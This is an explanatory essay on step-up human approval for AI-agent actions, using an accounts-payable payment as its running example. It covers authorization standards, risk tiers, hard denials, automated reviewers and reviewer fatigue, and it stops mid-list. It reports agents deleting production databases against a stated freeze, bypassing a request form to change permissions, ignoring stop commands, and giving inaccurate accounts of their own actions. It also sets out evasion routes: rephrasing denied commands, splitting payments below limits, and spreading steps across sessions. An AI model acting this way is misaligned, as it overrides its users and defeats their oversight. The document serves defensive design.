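# Human approval for high-risk AI agent actions: when to ask, who approves, how policy is re-run, and who runs the approval interface

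## What happens when an agent's action waits for a person

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email, changing a database or paying an invoice, and carries them out through other software. Many actions are harmless enough to run without review, and a few are so dangerous that the system should refuse them outright. Others fall in between because the organisation wants them done but a mistake would be serious. For these, the system can stop, show a person what the agent proposes, and continue only if the person agrees. This extra human decision, required for a single risky action in addition to the agent's existing permissions, is called step-up approval.

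An approval request looks like a dialog box with two buttons, but several separate parties each handle part of the transaction. Much of the disagreement about agent approvals is about which party should handle which part.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose a company runs an accounts-payable agent, which matches suppliers' invoices against purchase orders and pays them. The user, a clerk in the finance department, signs in through the company's identity provider, the service that checks who people are and issues digital tokens to the programs they use. She asks the agent to clear the week's invoices. One invoice is for 48,000 dollars. The agent finds a matching order and proposes to pay the invoice.

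No money has moved at this point, because the model's proposal is only structured text that names a tool and its arguments, in this case a payment tool and the supplier, amount and bank account. The agent application (the program that runs the model, keeps the conversation and holds the tokens) turns that text into a request to the service being acted on, which here is the company's payment platform.

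Between the application and the platform stands an enforcement point, the component that asks for a decision and then lets the action through or blocks it. The enforcement point does not hold the rules. It puts the question to a policy decision point, which evaluates the request against policy and answers allow or deny. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, standardised the messages between these two components. The question has a subject (who acts), an action, a resource and, optionally, some context. For the payment it could look like this:

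```json
{
  "subject":  { "type": "agent", "id": "accounts-payable-agent" },
  "action":   { "name": "pay",
                "properties": { "amount": 48000, "currency": "USD" } },
  "resource": { "type": "supplier", "id": "supplier-311",
                "properties": { "account_ending": "7702" } },
  "context":  { "requested_by": "clerk@example.com" }
}
```

The decision point returns true or false and may include a reason. If the answer is false, the enforcement point must block the action. Gazitt and colleagues note that many decision points keep no state and rely on the enforcement point for every attribute they need. For these decision points, a rule about large payments works only if the request includes the amount.

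This company lets the agent pay up to 10,000 dollars on its own. For a payment of 48,000 dollars, the decision point returns false but marks the denial as requestable, meaning that an approval process could change it. The payment waits while the company's approval system messages the approver, in this case the finance manager, who has the authority to approve or reject payments of this size. The company wants the approver to be someone other than the clerk, but in other settings the user and the approver are the same person. For example, a programmer whose coding agent tries to delete files usually answers the prompt herself.

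The manager may answer in a minute or the next morning, and no program has to sit idle until she does. *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft standard for this handover, gives the waiting side a handle for the pending request, which a new process can use to resume the work hours or days later. If the manager says no, the clerk learns that the payment will not happen. If she says yes, the approval system stores an approval record of who approved what, when they approved it, and when the approval expires. Under the draft, the enforcement point then queries the policy decision point again, and the payment platform sends the money only if the new decision is "true".

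Each party sees a different part of this and controls a different part.

| Party | In the example | What it can see | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The clerk | The conversation, as the application displays it | The task and the instructions |
| Agent | The language model | The text it receives: instructions, invoices, results from tools | Which action to propose, with which details |
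| Agent application | The accounts-payable program | The conversation, every proposal, its own tokens | What the model reads, what the user's screen shows, which requests go out |
| Enforcement point | A gateway in front of the payment platform | Each request that passes through it | Whether that request goes any further |
| Policy decision point | The company's policy engine | The attributes in the question, and any data it keeps | The answer: allow or deny |
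| Identity provider | The company's login service | Who logged in, how and when | Login screens and tokens |
| Service acted on | The payment platform | The final request and the account's payment history | Whether money moves |
| Approver | The finance manager | Whatever the approval interface shows her | Yes or no |

No single party has all the relevant information. The payment platform has a record of where the money will actually go, but it doesn't have the conversation. The application does, but it may have no record that the supplier's bank account changed last week. The finance manager is responsible, and she depends entirely on the approval interface, the screen or message where she sees the proposed action and answers. If a forged invoice put the wrong account number into the agent's proposal, a summary that the agent wrote would present that number as routine.

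### Identity, permission and agreement

The payment involved three separate steps that people often confuse. The clerk's sign-in was authentication, which establishes who someone is. The policy engine's decision was authorization, which determines whether an action is allowed. The finance manager's "yes" was approval, which means a person agreed to this specific action. Any of the three can occur without the others. For example, the manager might approve a payment to a supplier that the company has blocked, and the policy engine should still reject it.

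Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, written by a product manager who builds enterprise agents, describes a test of an assistant the team had built that could file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request form and called the endpoint that changes permissions, though nobody had attacked it or told it to do this.

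The article then describes a design that would have worked, using a hypothetical employee called Emily. Her sign-in is valid, and so is her confirmation that the assistant may file one request for viewing access. When the assistant tries to grant the access itself, the application refuses because the assistant is the caller and has no right to change permissions. Lending the assistant a shared administrator account would have let the demonstration succeed, but the log would have shown only that an administrator made the change, not who wanted it or who approved it.

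UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* present the distinction as two consecutive checks in code. The policy check tests whether this actor may request this effect. For example, it rejects an agent that has no right to publish grades. The approval check then tests whether a human accepted this exact effect, and it rejects a request to publish grades if a score has changed since the human reviewed them.

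### What a fresh login proves

Logging in is easy to confuse with approving an action because a familiar login mechanism looks almost exactly like an approval prompt. OAuth is the common standard for giving a program a token to act for a user at some service. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (RFC 9470; Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) added a way for the service to require a stronger or more recent login partway through.

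Applied to the payment, it would run as follows.

1. The agent application sends the payment request with the token from the clerk's morning sign-in.
2. The payment platform judges that login too weak or too old. It refuses and returns the error `insufficient_user_authentication`, along with the kind of login it wants (`acr_values`), the maximum age of the login in seconds (`max_age`), or both.
3. The application sends the clerk's browser to the identity provider, where she taps a security key.
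4. The identity provider issues a new token, the application repeats the request, and the platform accepts it.

The person logged in when asked and the payment went through, but the new token contains very little information. Bertocci and Campbell's example token identifies the user, the program, the issuer and the service, gives the scope as `purchase`, and records when the user logged in and by what class of method. It contains no amount or payee. It is also valid for 2,800 seconds, or about 47 minutes. During that time, the application could attach it to a request to pay a different supplier, and the evidence of login would be just as good. A service can require a login no more than five seconds old, as another of their examples does. That shortens the period in which the token could be reused this way, but it still doesn't show what the person thought she was doing.

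The protocol was designed to report logins, and it does that correctly. Its motivating case is an online shop that wants stronger authentication for expensive purchases. The shop can reasonably infer consent from the login, since the shopper chose the item and pressed the button herself. That inference fails when an agent makes the request. The clerk asked for "the week's invoices", the model composed the 48,000-dollar request, and the protocol doesn't require the login page to mention it. The company also wanted the finance manager's agreement, but it was the clerk who logged in with a security key.

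McGuinness makes the same argument in an essay, *Authorization denied is no longer enough*, using the example of a support agent that works for an engineer. While looking into a customer's billing problem, the agent traces the cause to a restricted payment log outside its mandate. Logging the engineer in again doesn't settle whether the agent should read that log, for that customer, over that period.

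Authentication still matters for approval, because an approval means little if anyone or anything could have given it. Biometric Update warns that the record means nothing if the agent can click its own approve button, and recommends that high-risk confirmations require something the agent cannot produce, such as a passkey tap. So the finance manager should log in, perhaps with strong authentication, and then also see and accept the payment.

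### Why an instruction is not a gate

It is easy to tell an agent to ask first, with a line such as "never pay more than 10,000 dollars without checking with me", and a capable model will comply most of the time. All this machinery may still be needed because the model won't always comply.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, an online development platform. He had declared a freeze on changes and, by SaaStr's own account, warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent still ran destructive commands on the live production database, deleting 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Fortune (2025) gave matching figures, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) also reported that Lemkin had told the agent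 not to change code without permission.

Most of the detail comes from Lemkin, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged that the agent had deleted production data and called it unacceptable, as Fortune reported. The agent's own explanation deserves less weight, because the text a model generates about its actions is not a record of what caused them. The agent wrote that it had panicked at empty query results, but it also wrote that a rollback would not work, and Lemkin then recovered the data.

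The freeze reached the model as text, one input among many, while the agent held real credentials that gave it direct access to live data, a contrast the UT Austin slides also draw. No component between the agent and the database checked whether a freeze was on. SaaStr had not realised that development and live use shared a single database, and it concluded that enforcing a real freeze was "simply impossible" on the platform as it stood.

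Replit responded by changing its architecture. Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode. Replit's documentation now describes an editor that keeps working on the development database after the app goes live. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

Better instruction-following helps only while the instruction remains in the conversation, so newer models may not solve this problem. On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison quotes a user named Summer Yue, who told an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. That had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the application condenses the earlier conversation to make room, and the instruction was lost. The agent then kept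 issuing commands while she repeatedly told it to stop.

The receiving service can also lack a gate. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the startup PocketOS's live database and its backups with a single call, which the hosting company's interface accepted without any confirmation, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. For the 48,000-dollar transfer, a gate means that the enforcement point or the payment platform refuses the transfer unless policy allows it and any required approval exists, regardless of what the model has read, forgotten or concluded. Someone has to build this gate. The permission prompts in coding tools cover interactive sessions, as the UT Austin slides point out, and an unattended job requests approval only if its developer programmed it to.

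### Three disputes

Even people who agree that the gate belongs in code disagree about when it should pause an action. Each pause delays the work and takes some of the approver's attention, and a manager with sixty requests a day may read each one less carefully than if she had two. Skipping a pause risks losing the 48,000 dollars. A common answer is to sort actions into risk tiers, but that leaves open where to draw the lines and how much protection a hurried human review provides.

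Sources also disagree on how an approval affects the policy decision. The UT Austin slides call an approval "a capability with a narrow lifetime". In that design, policy has already said that the agent may request such an effect, a person accepts one exact version, and the program executes it within 15 minutes if nothing relevant has changed. *Authorization denied is no longer enough* rejects the word capability and treats the approval as one more input to a new policy decision, which can still be no, for instance because the company suspended the supplier overnight. The essay adds that everyday practice is often looser than either design, because people click approve in a chat channel or widen an allowlist, and the exception quietly becomes permanent. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which hosts the standards work, announced in June that McGuinness's profile had become an official working group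 draft, so the stricter design has backing but is not yet a finished standard.

The least settled question is who should run the approval interface. The agent application, the identity provider, the service acted on and the organisation's own approval system could each ask the finance manager for approval, and each would use different information about the payment. McGuinness deliberately leaves the approver's side out of the draft, including how the approver finds a pending request and acts on it. Two companies could therefore follow the draft exactly and show their finance managers the same 48,000-dollar payment in entirely different ways.

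## When an agent should act, ask or refuse

To clear a week's invoices, the accounts-payable agent might open two hundred documents, email a supplier about a missing order number, refund 40 dollars to a customer who paid twice, and propose the 48,000-dollar payment. For each action, the company can have the agent act, ask a person first, or refuse. People who build such systems disagree about how many of these actions a person should have to review.

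### How often to ask

One answer is to ask before every consequential action, meaning any that changes data, money or permissions. Nobody then has to predict how the agent will go wrong, and the rule already covers changes made through tools connected later. The approver may also know something that isn't in any policy file, such as that the company is disputing a supplier's last delivery. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked about every file write and shell command, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls a safe default. On shared scientific computers, where a facility has to trace each action to a user, *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) puts approval controls on agent actions that change something.

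A rule that an agent must ask about everything can produce so many prompts that people tire of them and remove the approval step. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside the company. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for 720 of them. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its internal users let every command starting with `python` run without approval, which permits almost anything. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

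A second answer is to ask only above some level of risk. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, argues that reviewing every action leads people to approve without checking, while reviewing none leaves the agent's autonomy unlimited. The 48,000-dollar payment puts 1,200 times as much money at risk as the 40-dollar refund, yet each takes the finance manager a minute to review. Written risk tiers also let an auditor examine the policy before anything goes wrong. But an action placed in too low a tier never reaches a person, so nobody notices the mistake until it does damage.

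People who think agents should rarely ask want to make most mistakes harmless rather than catch them. They run the agent in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach, and keep its work reversible, for instance with version control. Only actions that cross the sandbox's boundary need a judgement, and a second model can make it without being subject to fatigue. In the OpenAI snapshot, the automated reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests. The agent found a safer route after 4 of the 7 denials, which left 3 for the user. Anthropic's figures also support this view. In one test, its classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while human testers caught 13.6%. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* adds that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions.

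This approach suits software development better than payments. A sandbox can hold a test database, but paying a supplier means leaving the sandbox. The company could schedule the payment for the next day so that someone can cancel it, but a person would still have to review it. Anthropic, a leading developer of automated review, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The practical dispute is therefore about how high the stakes must be before a person reviews an action, and what checks the actions below that threshold.

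### Sorting actions by reversibility and impact

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much harm they would do if wrong.

| Tier | Criterion | What happens | Accounts-payable example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Low risk and reversible | The action runs | Match an invoice to an order |
| Notify | Medium risk | The action runs and an operator learns of it | Move a payment date within agreed terms |
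| Approve | High risk or irreversible | The action waits for explicit approval | Pay 48,000 dollars |

A company that reads the "or" in the last row literally would send every email and refund to the finance manager, because nobody can unsend an email and the company can't force a customer to return even a 40-dollar refund. That would bring back the flood of prompts, so low impact has to be able to outweigh irreversibility. Reversibility also depends on the setting. Deleting a database is reversible if a backup exists, but the agent at PocketOS deleted the backups in the same call.

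AWS's guidance differs on which actions an agent can take without approval. The reliability guidance allows this for low-risk, reversible actions, whereas the security guidance allows it only for read-only operations and suggests one reviewer even for low-risk writes. A company that follows the security guidance will ask for approval far more often.

The system also has to assign each request to a tier while the agent is running. AWS recommends combining fixed properties, such as the type of action and the resource, with signals about the request, such as its time of day or a recent anomaly. For the payment, the amount is a fixed property and last week's change of bank account is a signal. AWS recommends that deterministic, rule-based code make the authoritative classification. If a language model reads the same invoices as the agent, a forged invoice that describes the payment as routine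 could mislead it. The model may suggest a tier, but deterministic code has to check the suggestion.

The order in which the rules run matters as well. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a three-stage gate:

1. Deny rules block dangerous actions unconditionally.
2. Allow rules let low-risk actions through without a prompt.
3. Everything that remains goes to a person.

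The third stage makes the agent ask before taking an action nobody anticipated. But if an allow rule in the second stage covers "payments to registered suppliers" and omits the 10,000-dollar limit, the 48,000-dollar payment goes out before the third stage. Claude Code uses a different order, which Anthropic documents as deny, then ask, then allow. In that order, a rule to ask about large payments would override any allow rule, whether broader or narrower, but only if someone had written the ask rule. A company can combine the two approaches by running deny, ask and allow rules in that order and sending any action that matches none of them to a person.

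Zagarella (2026), in *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions*, proposes raising oversight of a class of actions by one tier immediately after a single failed check, and lowering it only after the pass rate has stayed high for several rounds. For example, one payment to a wrong account might mean that every payment above 1,000 dollars needs approval until the agent has paid correctly for some weeks. Zagarella notes that an attacker who can fake passing checks can gain the agent more freedom. The document is an individual's proposal to the Internet's main standards body, not an agreed standard.

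### Refusals that no approval can lift

The company should refuse some actions even if the finance manager would approve them. One is paying a supplier under legal sanctions, which she has no authority to permit. Others weaken the controls themselves, such as switching off logging, editing approval records or widening the agent's own permissions. Approving one of these removes protection from every later action, though the approval prompt shows only the one being approved. The company should also refuse to send passwords or customer data to an outside address, because nobody can recall the data afterwards.

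These actions are beyond approval because attackers can target the approval prompt itself. If a "yes" can unlock any action, an attacker only needs to get one convincing request past a tired approver. A hard denial, which no approval can change, limits the damage a mistaken "yes" can do. The policy decision point returns false to the enforcement point without marking the denial as requestable, so the approver never sees a prompt.

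Coding agents already separate the two kinds of refusal. Anthropic's Claude Code has soft denials, which a user's explicit instruction can lift, and hard denials, which it cannot. For example, the agent may force-push, which can overwrite shared code history, if the user says "force-push this branch", but not if she only says "clean up the repo". Sending data outside is a hard denial, so a user who wants to do it must leave auto mode or run the command herself. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar limit in Codex. A user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks it again and can still deny it if the policy doesn't let users authorise that kind of action.

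Hard denials can block legitimate actions, because rules are sometimes wrong. If someone has put the wrong supplier on the block list, the finance manager can't override the denial from an approval prompt. She has to persuade whoever owns the list to correct it. That takes longer, but it also brings in a person who isn't under pressure to pay an overdue invoice. The delay is a good reason to keep the list of hard denials short.

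It is also hard to write a deny rule that catches every form of a forbidden action. Anthropic warns that a rule against commands beginning with `git push` doesn't match the same operation written as `git -C . push`. The company would do better to block payments to sanctioned suppliers in the payment platform, which receives the request however the agent phrased it.

### A simple model of the choice

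Between the obvious refusals and the harmless actions, a little arithmetic helps. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Let B be the benefit of the action, p the chance that it is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes through, q the chance that a reviewer catches an error, and c the cost of the review. Then the expected values are:

- act: B − pL
- ask: B − p(1 − q)L − c
- refuse: 0

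In the example of the 48,000-dollar invoice, B = 200, L = 48,000, q = 0.5, c = 5 and p = 0.002, so one such payment in 500 is wrong. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is 96 dollars, which leaves an expected net benefit of 104 dollars. A reviewer who catches half the errors cuts the expected loss to 48 dollars and costs 5 dollars, which leaves 147 dollars, so the agent should ask.

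| Case | p | L | Act | Ask | Refuse | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary payment | 0.002 | 48,000 | 104 | 147 | 0 | Ask |
| Supplier's bank details just changed | 0.02 | 48,000 | −760 | −285 | 0 | Refuse |
| Refund | 0.002 | 40 | B − 0.08 | B − 5.04 | 0 | Act, if B exceeds 0.08 |

For the refund, review prevents an expected loss of 4 cents and costs 5 dollars.

Asking is better than acting when pqL is greater than c, and better than refusing when B is greater than p(1 − q)L + c. For the large payment, asking is best when the chance of error is between about 1 in 4,800 and 1 in 123. The first condition also gives a spending limit. At p = 0.002, review is worth its cost above 5,000 dollars. The company's actual limit of 10,000 dollars would be right if a review cost 10 dollars.

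The refusal in the middle row is provisional because it depends on how good the review is. If someone phones the supplier on a number the company already had, q might rise to 0.95 and c to 50, and asking would be worth 102 dollars. The sensible rule is to refuse until someone has made the call. If the supplier is sanctioned, the agent should refuse even after a call.

The model leaves out several things that can reverse its results. One is that reviewers sometimes reject good payments. If the manager wrongly rejected more than about a fifth of them, the lost benefit would make acting without approval the better choice for the ordinary invoice. Another is delay. Suppose the supplier offers a 2% discount for early payment, worth 960 dollars. If waiting for approval lost that discount one time in twenty, the average loss would be 48 dollars, more than the 43-dollar advantage of asking.

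The most serious omission is that q falls as the number of prompts grows. Reviewing the ordinary payment stops being worthwhile once q drops below about 5%, roughly the level Anthropic's testers reached after fifty or more prompts. They were approving commands in a coding study, so the figure may not carry over to a finance manager. Still, a needless prompt about a refund costs more than the 5 dollars of review time, because it also weakens her review of the large payment.

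The inputs are also uncertain. Nobody at the company can measure p to three decimal places. The changed bank details alone made the difference between asking and refusing, so that fact has to reach the policy decision point.

### How automated reviewers decide what reaches a person

An automated reviewer is a model, separate from the agent, that allows or blocks a proposed action before it runs. Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, and on 22 October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

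Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, public by late March 2026, describes how auto mode screens an agent's actions. Fixed rules let read-only tools and edits to project files through without review. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go through a quick filter that returns only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the reviewer checks it again, reasoning at more length before deciding. When an action is blocked, the agent is told to find a safer path, and it usually finds one or asks the user for approval. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code falls back to manual approval.

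In Codex, the reviewer examines only requests to go beyond the sandbox. After a denial, the agent must find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. Three consecutive denials, or ten in the last fifty reviews, abort the turn. OpenAI (2026), describing its internal use of Codex, explains that the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has authorised them clearly enough. Administrators can set requirements that users can't override.

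Anthropic and OpenAI give their reviewers different evidence. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose and its tool results, leaving the user's messages and the proposed actions. The agent then can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and malicious text in a file never reaches the reviewer. But the reviewer also can't tell where a detail came from. If Anthropic's design governed the supplier payment, the reviewer would see the account number but not the invoice it came from. OpenAI includes relevant tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. OpenAI's reviewer can check the action against more evidence, but it also reads content that an attacker may have written. AWS advises against exposing an authoritative risk classifier to such content.

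The developers have published these error rates for their own products:

| Source and date | Test material | Dangerous actions let through | Ordinary actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real actions that overstepped the user's request | 17% | |
| | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | |
| | 10,000 real tool calls by staff | | 0.4% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | Synthetic actions that overstepped the request | 9.7% | |
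| | Synthetic attacks through planted instructions | 0.7% | |
| | Hard cases from a monitoring benchmark | 3.9% | |
| | Real requests to leave the sandbox | | 0.9% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 trials with a dangerous command | 11% | |
| | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company | 7%, down from 12% | |

The rows can't be ranked because each test used different material. The 17% figure is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%. The quick filter alone missed only 6.6% of those actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the slower second check was a deliberate tradeoff that cut needless blocks about twentyfold but more than doubled the miss rate, to 17%.

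An independent test from April 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave a much worse result. It used 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the target or the possible damage was not. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review*, Claude Code let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped, or 81%. This was partly because 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier, many of them presumably file edits, which the fixed rules let through. But the classifier still missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions that did reach it. Another model did the labelling, with human checks, and the requests were ambiguous by design, so 81% is not an estimate for everyday use, though it does show how badly the system can do on vague instructions.

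In a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, none of 720 planted-instruction attacks succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode's reviewer helps, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without it. The comparison for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, although OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

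In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its review classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, which may be the most important finding for approvals. For example, the classifier took "clean up the PR" as consent to a force-push. "Clear the week's invoices" is likewise too general to count as consent to a 48,000-dollar payment to a new bank account. Automated review can reduce the number of questions, but on this evidence it is a poor substitute for the finance manager's agreement when the only consent available is a general instruction.

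### When nobody answers

AWS lists approval processes without a time limit as a common mistake, because the agent can stall indefinitely if the approver is unavailable. It recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default, and its security guidance gives blocking the action as the typical fallback. In AWS's workflow service, the process issues a token and pauses until the approval application returns that token with the answer. If a timer runs out first, the process moves to an escalation step.

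Treating silence as consent would defeat the gate, since an attacker could send the request at three in the morning, when nobody is likely to respond. Blocking an action can also cause harm. If a thief is emptying an account, waiting for approval to freeze it helps the thief. For such cases the company can authorise a temporary, reversible measure in advance, such as a one-hour freeze, and require approval to extend it. For the supplier's invoice, a late fee is usually better than an unreviewed payment.

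An automated reviewer can also fail to answer. Claude Code blocks the action if its classifier returns no usable verdict, and an unattended session stops when it reaches the limit on denials, because there is no user to ask. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes an open-source checker for agent actions that, if it fails, sends the action to a person or a second policy for review, which works only if one of them is available. OpenAI reports timeouts to the agent separately from denials, since a timeout doesn't prove that the action was unsafe. The company's log should also record whether a manager rejected a supplier or was unavailable to review it, because the next steps should differ.

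### Small actions that add up

The agent may pay up to 10,000 dollars without approval, so it can make five payments of 9,600 dollars, 48,000 in total, without triggering a prompt. This can happen even when the agent isn't trying to evade the limit, because a supplier, honest or not, can split an invoice. The risks of the five payments are also linked, because if the supplier's record contains a forged account number, all five go to the thief.

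Huang and Zhou recommend nested limits, including budget caps, for actions that are safe one at a time but dangerous together. The company could cap unapproved payments at 15,000 dollars per supplier per week. The first payment of 9,600 dollars would go through, and the second would need approval because it would bring the total to 19,200. The cap should count payments by every agent to any of the supplier's accounts. Otherwise the count would restart at zero when a second agent made a payment.

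Such a cap needs a component that records earlier payments. Since many policy decision points keep no state, either the enforcement point must put the running total in each request or the payment platform must enforce the cap. Two requests that arrive together can both carry the old total, so whichever component keeps the total must reserve the money before it allows the payment.

Yang's checker looks for dangerous sequences of actions that totals can miss, such as reading a file of passwords, encoding it and then sending data to an outside address. It recognises seven such patterns, but only within a single session, so an agent that took one step per session would escape the check.

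Standing approvals, where a person agrees once to a class of future actions, can also let a large sum through in small pieces. AWS advises limiting each one to a specific command, resource or form of request, keeping it revocable, and either excluding higher-risk operations or asking again at set intervals. For payments, the company should also cap the total, for example by replacing "pay this supplier without asking" with "pay this supplier's monthly rent of 2,000 dollars to this account, up to 24,000 dollars a year", so that it knows the most it could lose.

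## How well people review what agents propose

An approval gate protects the company only if the finance manager notices when something is wrong with a 48,000-dollar payment. The cost model used a guess that she catches half of all errors. Researchers and developers have since measured how often people, mostly programmers, catch errors in similar reviews, and most of the rates are below half.

People miss errors for at least two reasons. One is approval fatigue, where people get so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Another is habituation, where people pay less attention after a long run of requests with nothing wrong in them. Fewer requests would relieve fatigue, but a manager who reviews only two payments a day can still become habituated if the last five hundred were all correct.

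### How often people say yes

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. Anthropic takes a rate that high as a sign that many users click through without reading. That may be true, but the approval rate alone can't establish it, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 99% of the requests it saw, and fatigue doesn't explain that rate. Judging how well users review requires knowing whether the 3% they rejected were the dangerous requests.

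Many users change their settings so that fewer prompts appear, which is harder to explain away. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules are as broad as the `python` rules that OpenAI found among its own staff. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Some of them may have been right to do so, for example on a disposable test machine. But a broad rule also removes the prompt for commands the user would have wanted to see.

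### Trials with planted errors

The most direct evidence comes from trials that present reviewers with an action known to be bad and record whether they notice. For its August figures, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They took part in a coding study in a test environment, knowing they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Just 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic uses this figure in its case for automated review. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

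These results look bad for approval gates. Even fresh reviewers missed about five in six dangerous commands, and a forged account number is harder to spot than a plainly destructive command. But the testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs, and a finance manager accountable for 48,000 dollars may read more carefully. The fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect who reached the fiftieth prompt, since people who click fast see more prompts. Anthropic also published the trial in support of a change to its own product.

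The trial also gives evidence on using a person as a backstop for an automated reviewer. Anthropic's classifier let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers caught 6 of those, or about 5%. A person who saw only the few requests that a classifier couldn't settle might do better, but the trial didn't test that.

People miss errors even when they have time and good tools. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 participants to each complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic checks but broke a stated requirement or failed in an unusual case. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality, and participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They resolved 28 of 71 silent defects,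 or 39%.

In 79% of the misses, the participant had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. An "Are you sure?" box for the finance manager would therefore add little. Knowledge of the subject seemed to matter more than experience with AI agents, which made no measurable difference. Advanced Python programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects, and beginners resolved 17%. The groups were small (seven and six people), but the result suggests choosing an approver who knows the suppliers over one who knows the agent.

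Dissanayake and colleagues also included tasks where the agent's code visibly failed the checks. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the exact rate means little, but the drop is worrying for a manager approving payments that are nearly all correct. More encouragingly, the resolution rate rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions did, though practice could account for some of that rise.

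Participants in these tasks reviewed finished code and didn't answer approval prompts. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies in which participants also mostly reviewed finished work instead of answering approval prompts. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent operates a web browser and displays its steps. In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. An accounts payable agent would make the same kind of error if it couldn't read a bank account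 number on a scanned invoice and filled in a plausible one.

### Seven months of pull requests

Habituation may take months, so a laboratory session of an hour or two may miss it. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for it in public records of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone reviews before they join a project. They studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. They compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. They also pooled all the reviews and divided them into tenths by the reviewer's experience at the time.

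| Measure | Earlier | Later | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved | 30.1% | 36.8% | Halves |
| Reviews that approved | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenths |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenths |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenths |
| Median time from opening to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | Halves |

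Yu and colleagues describe the fall in requests for changes as a difference between halves, but the same two figures appear in their breakdown by tenths. Averaging the tenths in each half suggests a smaller fall, from roughly 9% to 7%. Only about half of the reviewers (52%) became more approving, while 28% became less so and the rest didn't change.

The sceptical reading is that reviewers got used to the agents and stopped looking hard. The optimistic one is that the agents' code got better, or that people learned which tasks to give them, so that more of it deserved approval. Yu and colleagues favour habituation but have no measure of code quality, and none of their checks closes the gap:

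- The typical pull request didn't shrink, so the later ones weren't simply smaller. They could still have been better.
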